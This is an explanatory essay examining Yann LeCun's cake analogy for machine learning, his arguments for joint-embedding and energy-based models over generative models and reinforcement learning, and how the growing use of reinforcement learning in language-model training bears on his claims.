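# Yann LeCun's cake analogy and his advice to abandon generative models and reinforcement learning

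## What did LeCun's cake analogy claim?

In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. He said the body of the cake was learning by prediction, in which an animal or a machine gains most of its knowledge by guessing the parts of the world it cannot yet see. The icing was learning from answers that people supply, and the cherry was learning from rewards (reinforcement learning). The comparison became one of the best-known images in AI research. By late 2022 LeCun went further, urging researchers who want human-level AI to abandon generative models (models that produce the data itself, such as the next word or every pixel of the next video frame) and to use reinforcement learning as little as possible.

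LeCun, a professor at New York University, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to run its new AI research laboratory. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The award was for research that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing, according to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019).

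### Three kinds of learning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means adjusting these numbers, and the layers of the cake stand for kinds of training that differ in where the signal for the adjustments comes from.

Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce answers or labels that humans supply. For example, people label each of a million photographs "car" or "plane", and the training procedure changes the network's weights until its outputs match the labels.

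Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For example, a Go program plays a whole game, receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and becomes more likely to play the moves that tended to come before wins.

Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict hidden parts of its data from the visible parts. For example, the training program removes a word from a sentence and the model predicts the missing word. The original sentence contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. In 2016 LeCun called this "unsupervised" or "predictive" learning.

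### Where the cake came from

LeCun used the analogy at least as early as 4 February 2016, when a slide in *L'apprentissage Profond* (LeCun, 2016), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, included the cake, the icing and the cherry. Most accounts, including Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), date the analogy to his December 2016 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

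The idea behind the analogy is older still. In *Towards Human-Level AI*, his slides for a New York University course in spring 2006, LeCun recommended a philosophy of predicting "everything from everything else", which he credited to earlier researchers such as Hinton and Richard Sutton. He also listed both purely supervised and purely unsupervised methods among those that would not lead to real intelligence, so even then he did not think that prediction alone would be enough.

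The analogy reached a wider public in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Someone concluded in a post on the technology site Slashdot that "true AI" needed no more big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*, and repeated the analogy, introducing it with "As I've said in previous statements". AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself, which in his analogy are the icing and the cherry respectively. He wrote that researchers knew how to make both, but "we don't know how to make the cake", and that there was no point in thinking about true AI until they did. He added that this was only the obstacle researchers knew about.

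At that point, the analogy was mainly a claim about what AI was missing. In the February lecture, LeCun had admitted that nobody knew how to do unsupervised learning well "or even formulate it". He had also said that AI lacked a way to combine supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning in a single algorithm, so reinforcement learning, the cherry in the analogy, still had a small role.

In the December keynote, LeCun conceded that the picture was slightly offensive to specialists in reinforcement learning. In *A Path to AI*, in January 2017, he followed the cake with a slide headed "Not a jab at RL", where he pointed out that his own laboratory had won a competition for programs that play the video game Doom. He also narrowed the cherry's label from "Reinforcement Learning", which he had used in February 2016, to "Pure Reinforcement Learning", meaning a system that learns everything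 from reward.

LeCun's largest revision to the analogy came in February 2019, when he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" on the slide at a computer chip conference in San Francisco. He wrote on social media that the old word was "both a loaded and confusing term" (quoted in Hernandez-Garcia's *Rethinking supervised learning*, 2020). TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020) gives a fuller reason from LeCun, that the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning", except that the machine learns to fill in blanks. Hernandez-Garcia argues that all of these methods simply are supervised learning, since people design the tasks, and that the newer names are mostly brands. If that is right, the cake and the icing differ mainly in who supplies the answers and how many there are, rather than in the algorithm.

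LeCun's argument was always based on the number of answers. *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) showed the renamed cake in October 2019 with the same figures beside its layers as in February 2016.

### The argument from counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. LeCun's slide gives a rough count of the bits the machine has to predict in each kind of learning. The examples in the last column show how such counts are calculated.

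| Kind of learning | What the model predicts | LeCun's count | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (cherry) | A reward, once in a while | A few bits for some samples | A game won or lost: log₂ 2 = 1 bit at most |
| Supervised (icing) | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample | One label out of 1,000: log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits |
| Self-supervised (cake) | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits per sample | One colour frame, 256 × 256 pixels, 3 colours, 8 bits each: about 1.6 million bits |

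A system would have to play about 1.6 million games to receive as many bits as that single frame contains. Even this estimate is generous to reinforcement learning, because a result gives a full bit only when the two sides are evenly matched. A beginner who loses 99 games out of 100 learns an average of about 0.08 bits per game, because the result is so predictable.

LeCun argued that a larger training signal allows a larger network. "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be," he said in 2017. A network's weights are unknowns, and training data constrain them. With many unknowns and few constraints, a network can fit its training examples in countless ways, most of them useless on anything new. In the Collège de France lecture, LeCun concluded that only unsupervised learning can supply enough information to train networks with billions of parameters. Labels would take too much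 human work, and rewards would take too many trials.

LeCun's 2017 slides quote Hinton for support. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the adjustable connections between its cells, and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds (some 32 years), which leaves 100,000 synapses to set for every second lived. If a teacher supplied a ten-bit label every second of that life, the labels would total 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 10,000 synapses. Hinton concluded that only sensory input carries enough information, so most learning must be unsupervised.

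The images in a real training set also hold far more information than the labels. Graves and Ranzato (2018), in *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, compared the two for ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. The labels hold about 12.8 million bits in total. The photographs, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, hold about 500 billion bits, nearly 40,000 times as much.

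LeCun's later talks make a different comparison, between the amounts of data in text and sight. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) describes a language model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly all the public text there is. At 3 bytes per token, that is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second, deliver 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese report of his talk at the ECCV computer-vision conference, gives 60,000 waking hours, which must be a slip, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours.

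On the slide, LeCun concludes that the child has seen more data than the language model. The estimate is only precise enough to show that they have seen about as much, since a slightly lower guess for the number of nerve fibres would reverse the order. The comparison supports learning from video and other sensory data instead of text alone. It has no bearing on how large a part reinforcement learning, the cherry in the analogy, should play, because language models also do most of their early learning through self-supervision, by predicting text.

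### Are they the right bits?

The obvious weakness is that the argument counts raw bits, and a raw bit may be worth nothing. LeCun saw this. Under "Millions of bits" on the January 2017 slide he added "But these are unreliable bits!" The future of a video is uncertain, and much of each frame, such as the exact flicker of leaves, is beyond any model's power to predict. (He later turned against predicting pixels altogether, although the millions on the slide are a count of pixels.)

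Graves and Ranzato make the objection more precise. When a model learns to assign probabilities to whole images, its score depends much more on fine detail, such as how neighbouring pixels go together, than on what the picture shows. Giving the model a picture's category, one of 1,000 in ImageNet, changes the images it generates enormously but improves its score by only about 10 bits, out of roughly 400,000 raw bits in a small picture. A person would care about those 10 bits most, yet a model can score well without capturing them. Graves and Ranzato partly answer the objection by arguing that a category applies to many pictures, so learning it is useful for organising the whole collection even if it barely helps with a single image.

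The comparison between the child and the text has the same problem. A wall looks much the same from one second to the next, while most sentences on a page of text contain new information. LeCun replied in 2025 that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. He is right, because in a file with all the repetition removed, no part helps a model predict another. But raw size is still a poor measure of how much a model can learn. A frame of random static and the hundredth identical frame of a wall each hold 1.6 million bits, yet a model can learn nothing from the static and nothing more from the wall. How much it can learn depends on how much structure the data contains, and nobody has a good figure for that, either for a child's first four years or for the public internet.

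A network also doesn't strictly need as many bits as it has weights. LeCun's own lecture includes a counterexample, the supervised image recognisers of the early 2010s. They had between 10 million and a billion parameters and learned from ImageNet's roughly 12 million bits of labels, yet they could recognise objects in photographs they had never seen. The error rate on the standard test fell from 15% in 2012 to 5.7% in 2015. The count is better read as a rule of thumb about where information is plentiful and easy to get.

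LeCun's evidence that animals learn mostly by prediction comes largely from infants, who grasp that hidden objects still exist months before they can do much to affect the world. Hernandez-Garcia replies that children get a good deal of supervision, from parents who point and name things and from the results of their own movements, and that evolution has wired part of the brain in advance. Such prewiring weakens Hinton's calculation, which assumes that experience has to set every synapse, but probably does not overturn it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, far too few to specify 10¹⁴ connections one by one, though it can encode general rules for wiring them.

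A more serious problem for the analogy, in my reading of the numbers aside, would be to treat few bits as little influence.

A few bits can decide how a system uses everything it knows. For example, a chess model that has learned to predict the moves of both strong and weak players can play either way, and a single bit is enough to choose between them. LeCun gave reward a similar role in the February 2016 lecture, where human trainers would teach a machine human values by rewarding behaviour that keeps the people around it happy and comfortable. Such rewards contain few bits, which makes them the cherry in his analogy, but they would determine what the machine used the rest of its learning for. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the training of language models.

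Reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind answered LeCun's slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Synced reported that Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and joked that he preferred his cake that way. The joke spread to a spoof paper, *On the Origin of Species of Self-Supervised Learning* (Albanie, Lu and Henriques, 2021), which ranks the rival cakes as if they were competing theories.

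Abbeel's serious point was that rewards need not be rare. His example was Hindsight Experience Replay, a method for learning from failure. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a block to one spot and leaves it at another. Ordinary reinforcement learning records a reward of zero and learns almost nothing. The hindsight method stores the attempt a second time with the block's final position as the goal, so the same movements count as a success and every attempt yields a reward. This answers the complaint that the reward signal is sparse, at least for tasks where the goal can be changed afterwards. But the new goal comes from the robot's own record of what happened, not from a human, and self-supervised learning gets its answers the same way.

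## Why does LeCun advise researchers to abandon generative models?

LeCun still believes in learning by prediction, the body of his cake, but after 2016 he changed his view of what a machine should predict. He now wants it to predict a representation of the missing data, which is a list of numbers that a network uses to encode an input, keeping some details and dropping others. He thinks generating the data itself works for text but fails for video, sound and most other signals from the physical world.

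### The list and who it is for

An early version dates from July 2022. In *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), his slides for a physics summer school, LeCun promised to try to convince the students to "give up on" three things. These were supervised and reinforcement learning ("well, not completely, but as much as possible"), probabilistic modelling and generative models. By the NeurIPS conference at the end of that year he had taken supervised learning off the list and added contrastive methods, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning*. The list has hardly changed since. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a Harvard lecture from March 2024, he recommended four swaps:

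- joint-embedding architectures instead of generative models
- energy-based models instead of probabilistic models
- regularized methods instead of contrastive methods
- model-predictive control, which plans by searching a learned model of the world, instead of reinforcement learning

That same month, podcaster Lex Fridman read the list back to LeCun, who said yes to every item, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. LeCun then added that reinforcement learning should keep a small role.

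LeCun's advice is for people who want human-level AI. When researchers objected after the NeurIPS talk, he replied that anyone interested in applications could go ahead and use generative models. The commercial success of generative models is therefore not evidence against his position, but language models succeeding at reasoning would be, because he also told Fridman that they "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan".

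LeCun was still advising researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in April 2026. The closing list in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, has all four items and adds, in capitals, that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on large language models (LLMs). He gave a talk with the same title at ECCV that September. Leiphone summarized its advice as dropping generative models and LLMs and turning to joint embedding, without mentioning reinforcement learning, though the reporter probably left that out. In November LeCun used the title again at a robotics conference, and NetEase's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线* (2026) reported that he had told researchers to abandon four technical routes.

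### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's usual example is a camera panning across a room. A model can predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but a generative model also has to fill in the pixels for details it can't predict, such as what the painting on the wall looks like or how the carpet is woven.

Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, and we write its later position as −1 for left and +1 for right. If a model must give one answer, and training penalizes the square of its error, its best answer is 0, even though no car ever ends up there. The average penalty for answering 0 is 1, while always answering "left" gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. When a model averages over thousands of pixels in this way, it produces a blurred picture. LeCun illustrates the problem with his own video-prediction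 work from 2016.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns the visible data into a representation, another does the same for the hidden data, and a predictor tries to get from the first representation to the second. The system's error serves as a score, which LeCun calls an energy:

F(x, y) = min over z of D( Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z) )

- x is what the system has seen, such as the last second of video.
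- y is a candidate for what comes next.
- Enc is the encoder and Pred is the predictor.
- z is a latent variable, which stands for whatever x leaves open.
- D measures the distance between the predicted and the actual representation.
- "min over z" means trying the possible values of z and keeping the one that fits best.

A low energy means that y is a believable continuation of x. In the junction example, z has two values, left and right. With squared distance for D, the energy is 0 for a car that turned either way and 1 for the impossible car in the middle, so the model can allow for both futures without averaging them. z doesn't need to describe the wind-blown leaves beside the road, because the encoder can discard them. Training also has to limit how much information z can carry. If z could hold a full description of y, the predictor could match any y, and the energy would be low even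 for implausible continuations.

LeCun thinks none of this is necessary for text. A model can assign a probability to each entry in a finite vocabulary, and the people who wrote the text have already left out most of the unpredictable detail.

The argument for discarding detail is good, but some things are both hard to predict and important, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. A JEPA can represent that possibility through z only if its encoder has kept information about the child. Training rewards the encoder for keeping what is informative and predictable, which is not quite the same as what matters to a driver.

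### LeCun's change of mind

In January 2017 LeCun called generative adversarial networks "extremely promising". In these, one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. In 2024 he told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting pixels, using adversarial networks among other methods, and that the effort had been "a complete failure". In 2025 he called his own work on pixel prediction a mistake.

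LeCun told Fridman specifically that networks trained to repair damaged images did not learn representations that were much use for other tasks, such as recognizing objects. His Harvard lecture has a blunter slide heading, "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images", yet earlier in the lecture he presented Emu, Meta's image generator, as a success of self-supervised learning. The two slides are consistent only if "work" means "learn good representations".

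The change also weakens the basis for the cake analogy's figure of "millions of bits", which came from predicting video frames. The July 2022 slides still include that figure, in the same lecture where LeCun advises researchers to abandon generative models.

A JEPA predicts far less than a model that predicts pixels. A representation of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds at most about 33,000 bits, compared with 1.6 million for the small frame in the earlier calculation. That is still much more than a label or a reward. The larger difference is that a JEPA produces its own targets. In pixel prediction, the target is the actual pixels, and the model has to account for all of them. A JEPA's encoder can make the target easier to predict, and without some further constraint it will make it trivial, so the amount of incoming data no longer determines how much the network has to learn.

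### Scores instead of probabilities

An energy-based model gives each pair of inputs a score, low when they fit together. A probabilistic model goes one step further and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The standard conversion, which LeCun shows on his slides, is

p(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−βF(x, y′)) dy′

where β is a positive constant that sets how fast the probability falls as the energy rises. The top of the fraction takes one run of the network. The bottom adds up the same quantity over every possible y′. For the next word in a sentence that might mean 100,000 terms, which is easy. For a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels there are about 10⁴⁷³'⁰⁰⁰ possible frames, and when F is a neural network there is generally no formula for the total.

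LeCun's solution is to skip this calculation. To find the best y for a given x, a system only has to find the y with the lowest energy, and dividing all the energies by the same number doesn't change their order. His advice to abandon probabilistic models is therefore less drastic than it sounds, because he describes them as a special case of energy-based models and is asking researchers to drop one requirement.

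Planning for the best average result still requires probabilities, though, because a raw energy doesn't show how likely each outcome is. LeCun's own design allows for this kind of planning by sampling z from a probability distribution. The distribution is manageable because it covers z, which is much smaller than the full set of pixels.

The integral does not rule out generative models either. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it step by step. They learn which small changes to an image would make it more probable. The denominator is the same for every y, so it drops out of that calculation and the integral never has to be computed. LeCun's slides list score matching, a technique closely related to diffusion, among the regularized methods he prefers. His complaint about wasted detail still applies to diffusion models.

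### How to stop a JEPA from cheating

The trivial answer mentioned above is called collapse. If the encoder gives the same output for every input, the predictor only has to repeat that output. The error is then zero on every example, even though the network has learned nothing.

Contrastive methods prevent this with mismatched pairs. Training pulls together the representations of two versions of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs. LeCun helped invent the approach and published a paper on it in 1993. He now objects that there are too many ways for two things to differ. For example, surrounding a region with one mismatched example at each corner of a box takes 4 examples in 2 dimensions, 1,024 in 10, and about 10⁶⁰ in 200. In his 2025 slides, LeCun put the practical limit for image representations at around 200 dimensions.

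The corner count is a worst case, since real data occupy only a small part of the space and well-chosen mismatches can be very effective. The speech system wav2vec learns contrastively from unlabelled recordings and then needs only a few minutes of labelled speech, a result LeCun himself called "amazing" when talking to Fridman.

Regularized methods need no mismatched pairs. They add a term to the training objective that forces the representations to stay varied. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, has three parts:

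- Invariance makes the representations of two versions of the same image agree.
- Variance keeps each number in the representation from settling at one value across a batch of images.
- Covariance discourages different numbers in the representation from rising and falling together.

The variance term rules out the constant output. Without the covariance term, the network could still satisfy the variance term by computing one number that varies across inputs and copying it 2,048 times.

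LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, sets a stricter requirement. Its regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the whole collection of representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Checking the cloud's shape directly would be very hard in thousands of dimensions, so SIGReg projects it onto many lines and checks that the points along each line form a bell curve.

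A ring of points shows how SIGReg differs from VICReg. With the right radius, a ring has the required spread in both directions and no correlation between them, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms would not penalize it. SIGReg would, because the ring's points bunch up at the two ends instead of the middle when projected onto a line.

### The case against writing one word at a time

LeCun has a separate argument against LLMs, which produce text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With e = 0.01 and n = 100, that probability is about 0.37.

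| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

On the Harvard slides, LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. Even if its assumptions hold, the formula supports a weaker conclusion, because cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets a model write answers ten times as long with the same reliability.

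The formula also assumes that errors are independent. LeCun told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption", and by September 2025 he had added it to the slide. The assumption makes a large difference to the result. If ten answers of 100 tokens each contain ten wrong tokens in total, about 37% of the answers will be right when the errors are independent, compared with 90% when all ten errors fall in one answer based on a misreading of the question.

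The more damaging assumption is that a mistake is permanent. A model that writes a false step in a proof can detect it a few lines later and start again. Suppose that at each token, a model on track goes wrong with probability 0.01, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.1. Over a long answer, it will be on track about 91% of the time (0.1 divided by 0.11), and making the answer even longer will barely change that share. Recovery depends on the model detecting its errors, which is easiest where something can check the work, such as a program's tests.

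LeCun's second objection was that an LLM does a fixed amount of computing per token, so it can't devote more computing to a harder question. He told Fridman that generating many candidate answers and picking the best was a "horribly inefficient" substitute for searching among abstract representations. At ECCV he acknowledged that LLMs now partly compensate by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them do more computing on harder questions by generating more tokens.

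The results have gone against the strong form of these arguments. In March 2024 LeCun listed "reasoning, planning, math" and tool use among the things LLMs were not good for. By April 2026 he was asking why AI could write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but not clear the dinner table. In Seoul that October he said predicting the next word does very well at programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, according to ifeng's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a summary of a Korea Herald story. That explanation is reasonable, but accepting it means dropping the claim that errors must pile up in any long answer, which leaves only his argument about the physical world.

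### How good is the evidence for the alternative?

Video generators have largely overcome the blur by producing one plausible future instead of averaging them all. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun responds that these generators invent the details they cannot predict. They do, but an invented carpet does little harm if the model predicts the furniture's movement correctly. His case now depends on whether such a model learns physics less well than a JEPA, or needs more computing power to learn it. The cleanest test would train both on the same video with the same computing power, then compare how well robots plan with them.

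LeJEPA's headline result doesn't test whether generating pixels is a mistake. Balestriero and LeCun trained a large network on ImageNet photographs without labels, froze it, added a simple classifier, and got 79% of the test photographs right. DINOv2, an older joint-embedding system from Meta, scored 86.5% on the same kind of test, according to LeCun's Harvard slides, but it had learned from many more images, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. DINOv2 prevents collapse by distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match another, and LeCun wrote on those slides that "we don't completely understand why it works". LeJEPA's main advance is a simpler method with a clearer mathematical justification. Neither system generates pixels, so comparing them doesn't test LeCun's objection to doing so.

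An October 2026 paper from LeCun and colleagues makes a more direct comparison, using text. According to NetEase's *LeCun证明了* (2026), the researchers trained the same text encoder on the same picture captions in different ways. One JEPA learned to give similar representations to two people's descriptions of the same photograph. Another learned from two altered copies of a single description, and a third model predicted the next token. The researchers then checked whether each model grouped scenes as separately trained image models did. The JEPA trained on different people's descriptions came closest, and a version with 109 million parameters beat an LLM with 72 billion.

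The result is impressive but narrow. It measures agreement with image models, which is close to what training on two descriptions of one scene encourages, while an LLM also has to learn grammar and style to write. When the researchers gave the next-token model pairs of descriptions too, it improved only slightly, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gap. But the JEPA trained on altered copies also did worse, which means that much of the benefit came from the choice of pairs, and photographs with five human descriptions each are much rarer than ordinary text. The paper's theorem, that models of text and images will learn the same representation up to a rotation, assumes that every observation fully determines the state of the world, which a caption seldom does.

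LeCun now has a commercial interest in being right. He left Meta in 2025 to co-found AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, according to ECCV's *Keynotes & Panels* (2026). The company plans to build agents around world models (models that predict the next state of the world from the present state and an action), and in the long run it wants to be "the main provider of intelligent systems". His advice predates the company by more than three years, so the business can't be its source.

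The published evidence for the company's approach is still mostly research. At Brown, LeCun credited DINO, I-JEPA and V-JEPA to members of the AMI Labs team, but they had built these systems at Meta. He also presented planning results for LeWorldModel, a JEPA from March 2026 that uses LeJEPA's regularizer. He said that JEPAs stacked in a hierarchy can model industrial machines as complex as a jet engine with more than 1,000 sensors, but he gave no results for an engine. On his last slide, he asked whether hierarchical JEPAs could provide causal models of any complex system.

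## Why does he want less reinforcement learning, and has it proved dispensable?

In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning (RL) for model-predictive control, and to use RL only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. When Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 why he still hated RL, though, LeCun answered that he didn't, and that it "should not be abandoned completely", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He wanted researchers to minimize its use because it is "incredibly inefficient in terms of samples", where a sample is one attempt at a task and any reward that follows.

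### What trial and error costs

In October 2019, LeCun gave examples of how much practice RL needs. An RL system had to play Atari video games for 83 hours to reach the level a person reaches in 15 minutes. Facebook's Go program, ELF OpenGo, played 20 million games against itself, using 2,000 graphics processors for 14 days. OpenAI's robot hand took 10,000 years of simulated practice to handle a Rubik's cube. These figures are now dated, but LeCun still makes the same kind of comparison. According to Leiphone, in September 2026 he contrasted AI with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours, though by then he was criticizing imitation learning, which copies recorded human driving.

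The Atari comparison is a little unfair, because the person has spent years learning to see and the program starts from random weights. LeCun would agree, since he thinks most learning should happen before any reward arrives. The figures are therefore evidence against the "pure" RL of his slides, but they reveal little about using rewards to train a system that has already learned a great deal by prediction.

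He adds in his slides, "You can't run the real world faster than real time." A Go program can play thousands of games at once, and a losing move harms nobody, but a self-driving car can't practise that way. By the same reasoning, RL should do well wherever a computer can run many attempts quickly and check the results, as it has in mathematics and programming.

### Planning instead of practising

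Model-predictive control replaces most of the practice with a search. The system works as follows:

1. Encode the present observation as a representation.
2. Propose a sequence of actions.
3. Use the world model to predict the representation after each action.
4. Add up the costs of the predicted states, such as their distances from the goal.
5. Repeat this for other sequences and keep the cheapest.
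6. Carry out the first action of that sequence, observe what happens, and plan again.

Suppose a cart at position 0 must reach position 3 in three steps, each of −1, 0 or +1. Of the 27 possible sequences, only +1, +1, +1 works. A planner with a correct model can calculate the results of all 27 without moving the cart. If it adds up the squared distance from 3 after each step, the right sequence has the lowest total, 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The next best, +1, +1, 0, totals 6. The cart then reaches its target on the first attempt. A learner that picks its steps at random and gets a reward only at position 3 will succeed, on average, once in 27 tries.

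The example favours planning in two ways. The planner starts with a correct model, and learning that model takes data too. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, reaching about 3.5 billion for 20 steps, so real planners can only try a sample of them. But planning avoids retraining when the goal changes. If the target moves to −2, the same model still works, whereas a system that has only learned to reach 3 needs more training.

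LeCun told Fridman that planning can fail in two ways, and that RL belongs in those cases. The world model may be wrong, so an action has an unexpected result, or the objective may be wrong, so the system measures success badly.

The cart example illustrates both cases. Suppose the cart has a fourth step and its wheels slip on the first push. The planner detects that the cart is still at 0, plans again and gets it there with the remaining three steps. But its model will predict the same grip next time unless something corrects it. If instead a faulty sensor reads 3 when the cart is at 2, the planner will stop the cart at 2 every time, and replanning won't help. Only a signal from outside, such as a reward at the true target, can reveal the mistake.

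LeCun counts both correcting the world model and correcting the objective as RL, "to some extent". But a system can correct its world model without a reward, by comparing what it predicted with what happened, which is self-supervised learning. Only correcting the objective needs a reward, so the role he leaves for RL in the strict sense is even smaller than he suggests.

He made a similar distinction when Fridman asked why reinforcement learning from human feedback had transformed chatbots. In that method, people rate a chatbot's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. LeCun said that the human feedback had made the difference, and that developers could use it in other ways, including some that are purely supervised. He would rather use the reward model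 to plan each answer than to retrain the chatbot.

Meta's Llama 3, released in July 2024, supports his case for less RL. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Meta used the reward model only to select good answers for further training and did no RL on fresh attempts. Human feedback without much RL was evidently enough for chatbots of that generation.

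### Training on checkable answers

Reasoning models are harder to explain this way, because a program can supply their rewards without any human ratings. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. If its final answer is 77, the reward is 1.

Training usually compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right, so the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

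The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. The company first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained language model, without showing it worked solutions beforehand. R1-Zero learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Nobody had rated those chains, so human feedback can't explain the improvement. The full R1 model alternated between supervised training and RL.

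Developers of open models have since added more training stages. According to Interconnects, GLM-5, from February 2026, went through RL for reasoning, then for acting as an agent, then for general use. DeepSeek V4, from April, began as more than ten specialist models. A single student model then generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. One reason to train specialists first is that a single RL run on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one ability at the expense of another.

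### How big is the cherry now?

Reinforcement learning's share of computing has grown enormously in at least some models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million processor hours, of which post-training, the last stage, took 5,000, or about 0.2%. That figure includes supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. It probably leaves out the computing used for the R1 models, whose reasoning DeepSeek-V3 learned to copy.

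At the other extreme, the coding company Cursor used more computing for the later training of its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor attributed about 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to its own additional training and RL. That is an upper limit for RL, because the additional training may include more learning by prediction. Cursor had first continued pretraining the previous version on code, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*.

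Cursor also makes a specialized product and starts from another company's base model, so its figures may not be typical. In June 2025, laboratories were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers disagree about RL's ideal share of the training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses small models, including a family with 20 million parameters, and concludes that pretraining is the better use of a small budget but that RL's share should grow with the budget. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), RL's share also rises at first, but then falls as the budget keeps growing. Pretraining gets the largest share in that model, as LeCun's cake would suggest.

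Reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's analogy, still provides very little information. A checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" supplies at most one bit, even if the model has written 10,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model would predict each of those tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and each would supply up to 17 bits. A trained model already predicts much of the text, so each token supplies less, but even at 2 bits per token the total would be 20,000 bits. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* repeats LeCun's complaint in its title, but also describes a "massive shift" towards reinforcement learning.

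Developers have found ways to get more information from each attempt. According to Lambert, many keep only problems that the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time. Each result then provides 0.72 to 1 bit of information, far more than a result on a problem the model almost always fails. The specialist method in DeepSeek V4 goes further and gives the student model a signal for every token. This makes the final stage more like supervised learning, which is the icing in LeCun's analogy, although the specialists still learned through RL.

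RL affects behaviour much more than you would expect from the bit count. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and credits 18 months of improvement to RL and other training after pretraining. If this outside analysis is right, RL was responsible for much of the difference between a chatbot and a system that can work through hard problems.

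Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models, thinks all this fits the analogy. In December 2024 he wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* that modern language models had largely completed the cake, with prediction of internet text as the body, supervised training on instructions as the icing, and RL as the cherry. He later added that, with agents, RL may use more computing than a cherry suggests, though the order of the stages is the same. His reading supports LeCun's 2016 analogy but not LeCun's later advice, because the body of this cake is a generative model and RL has become one of the main ways to improve it.

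### New abilities or old ones?

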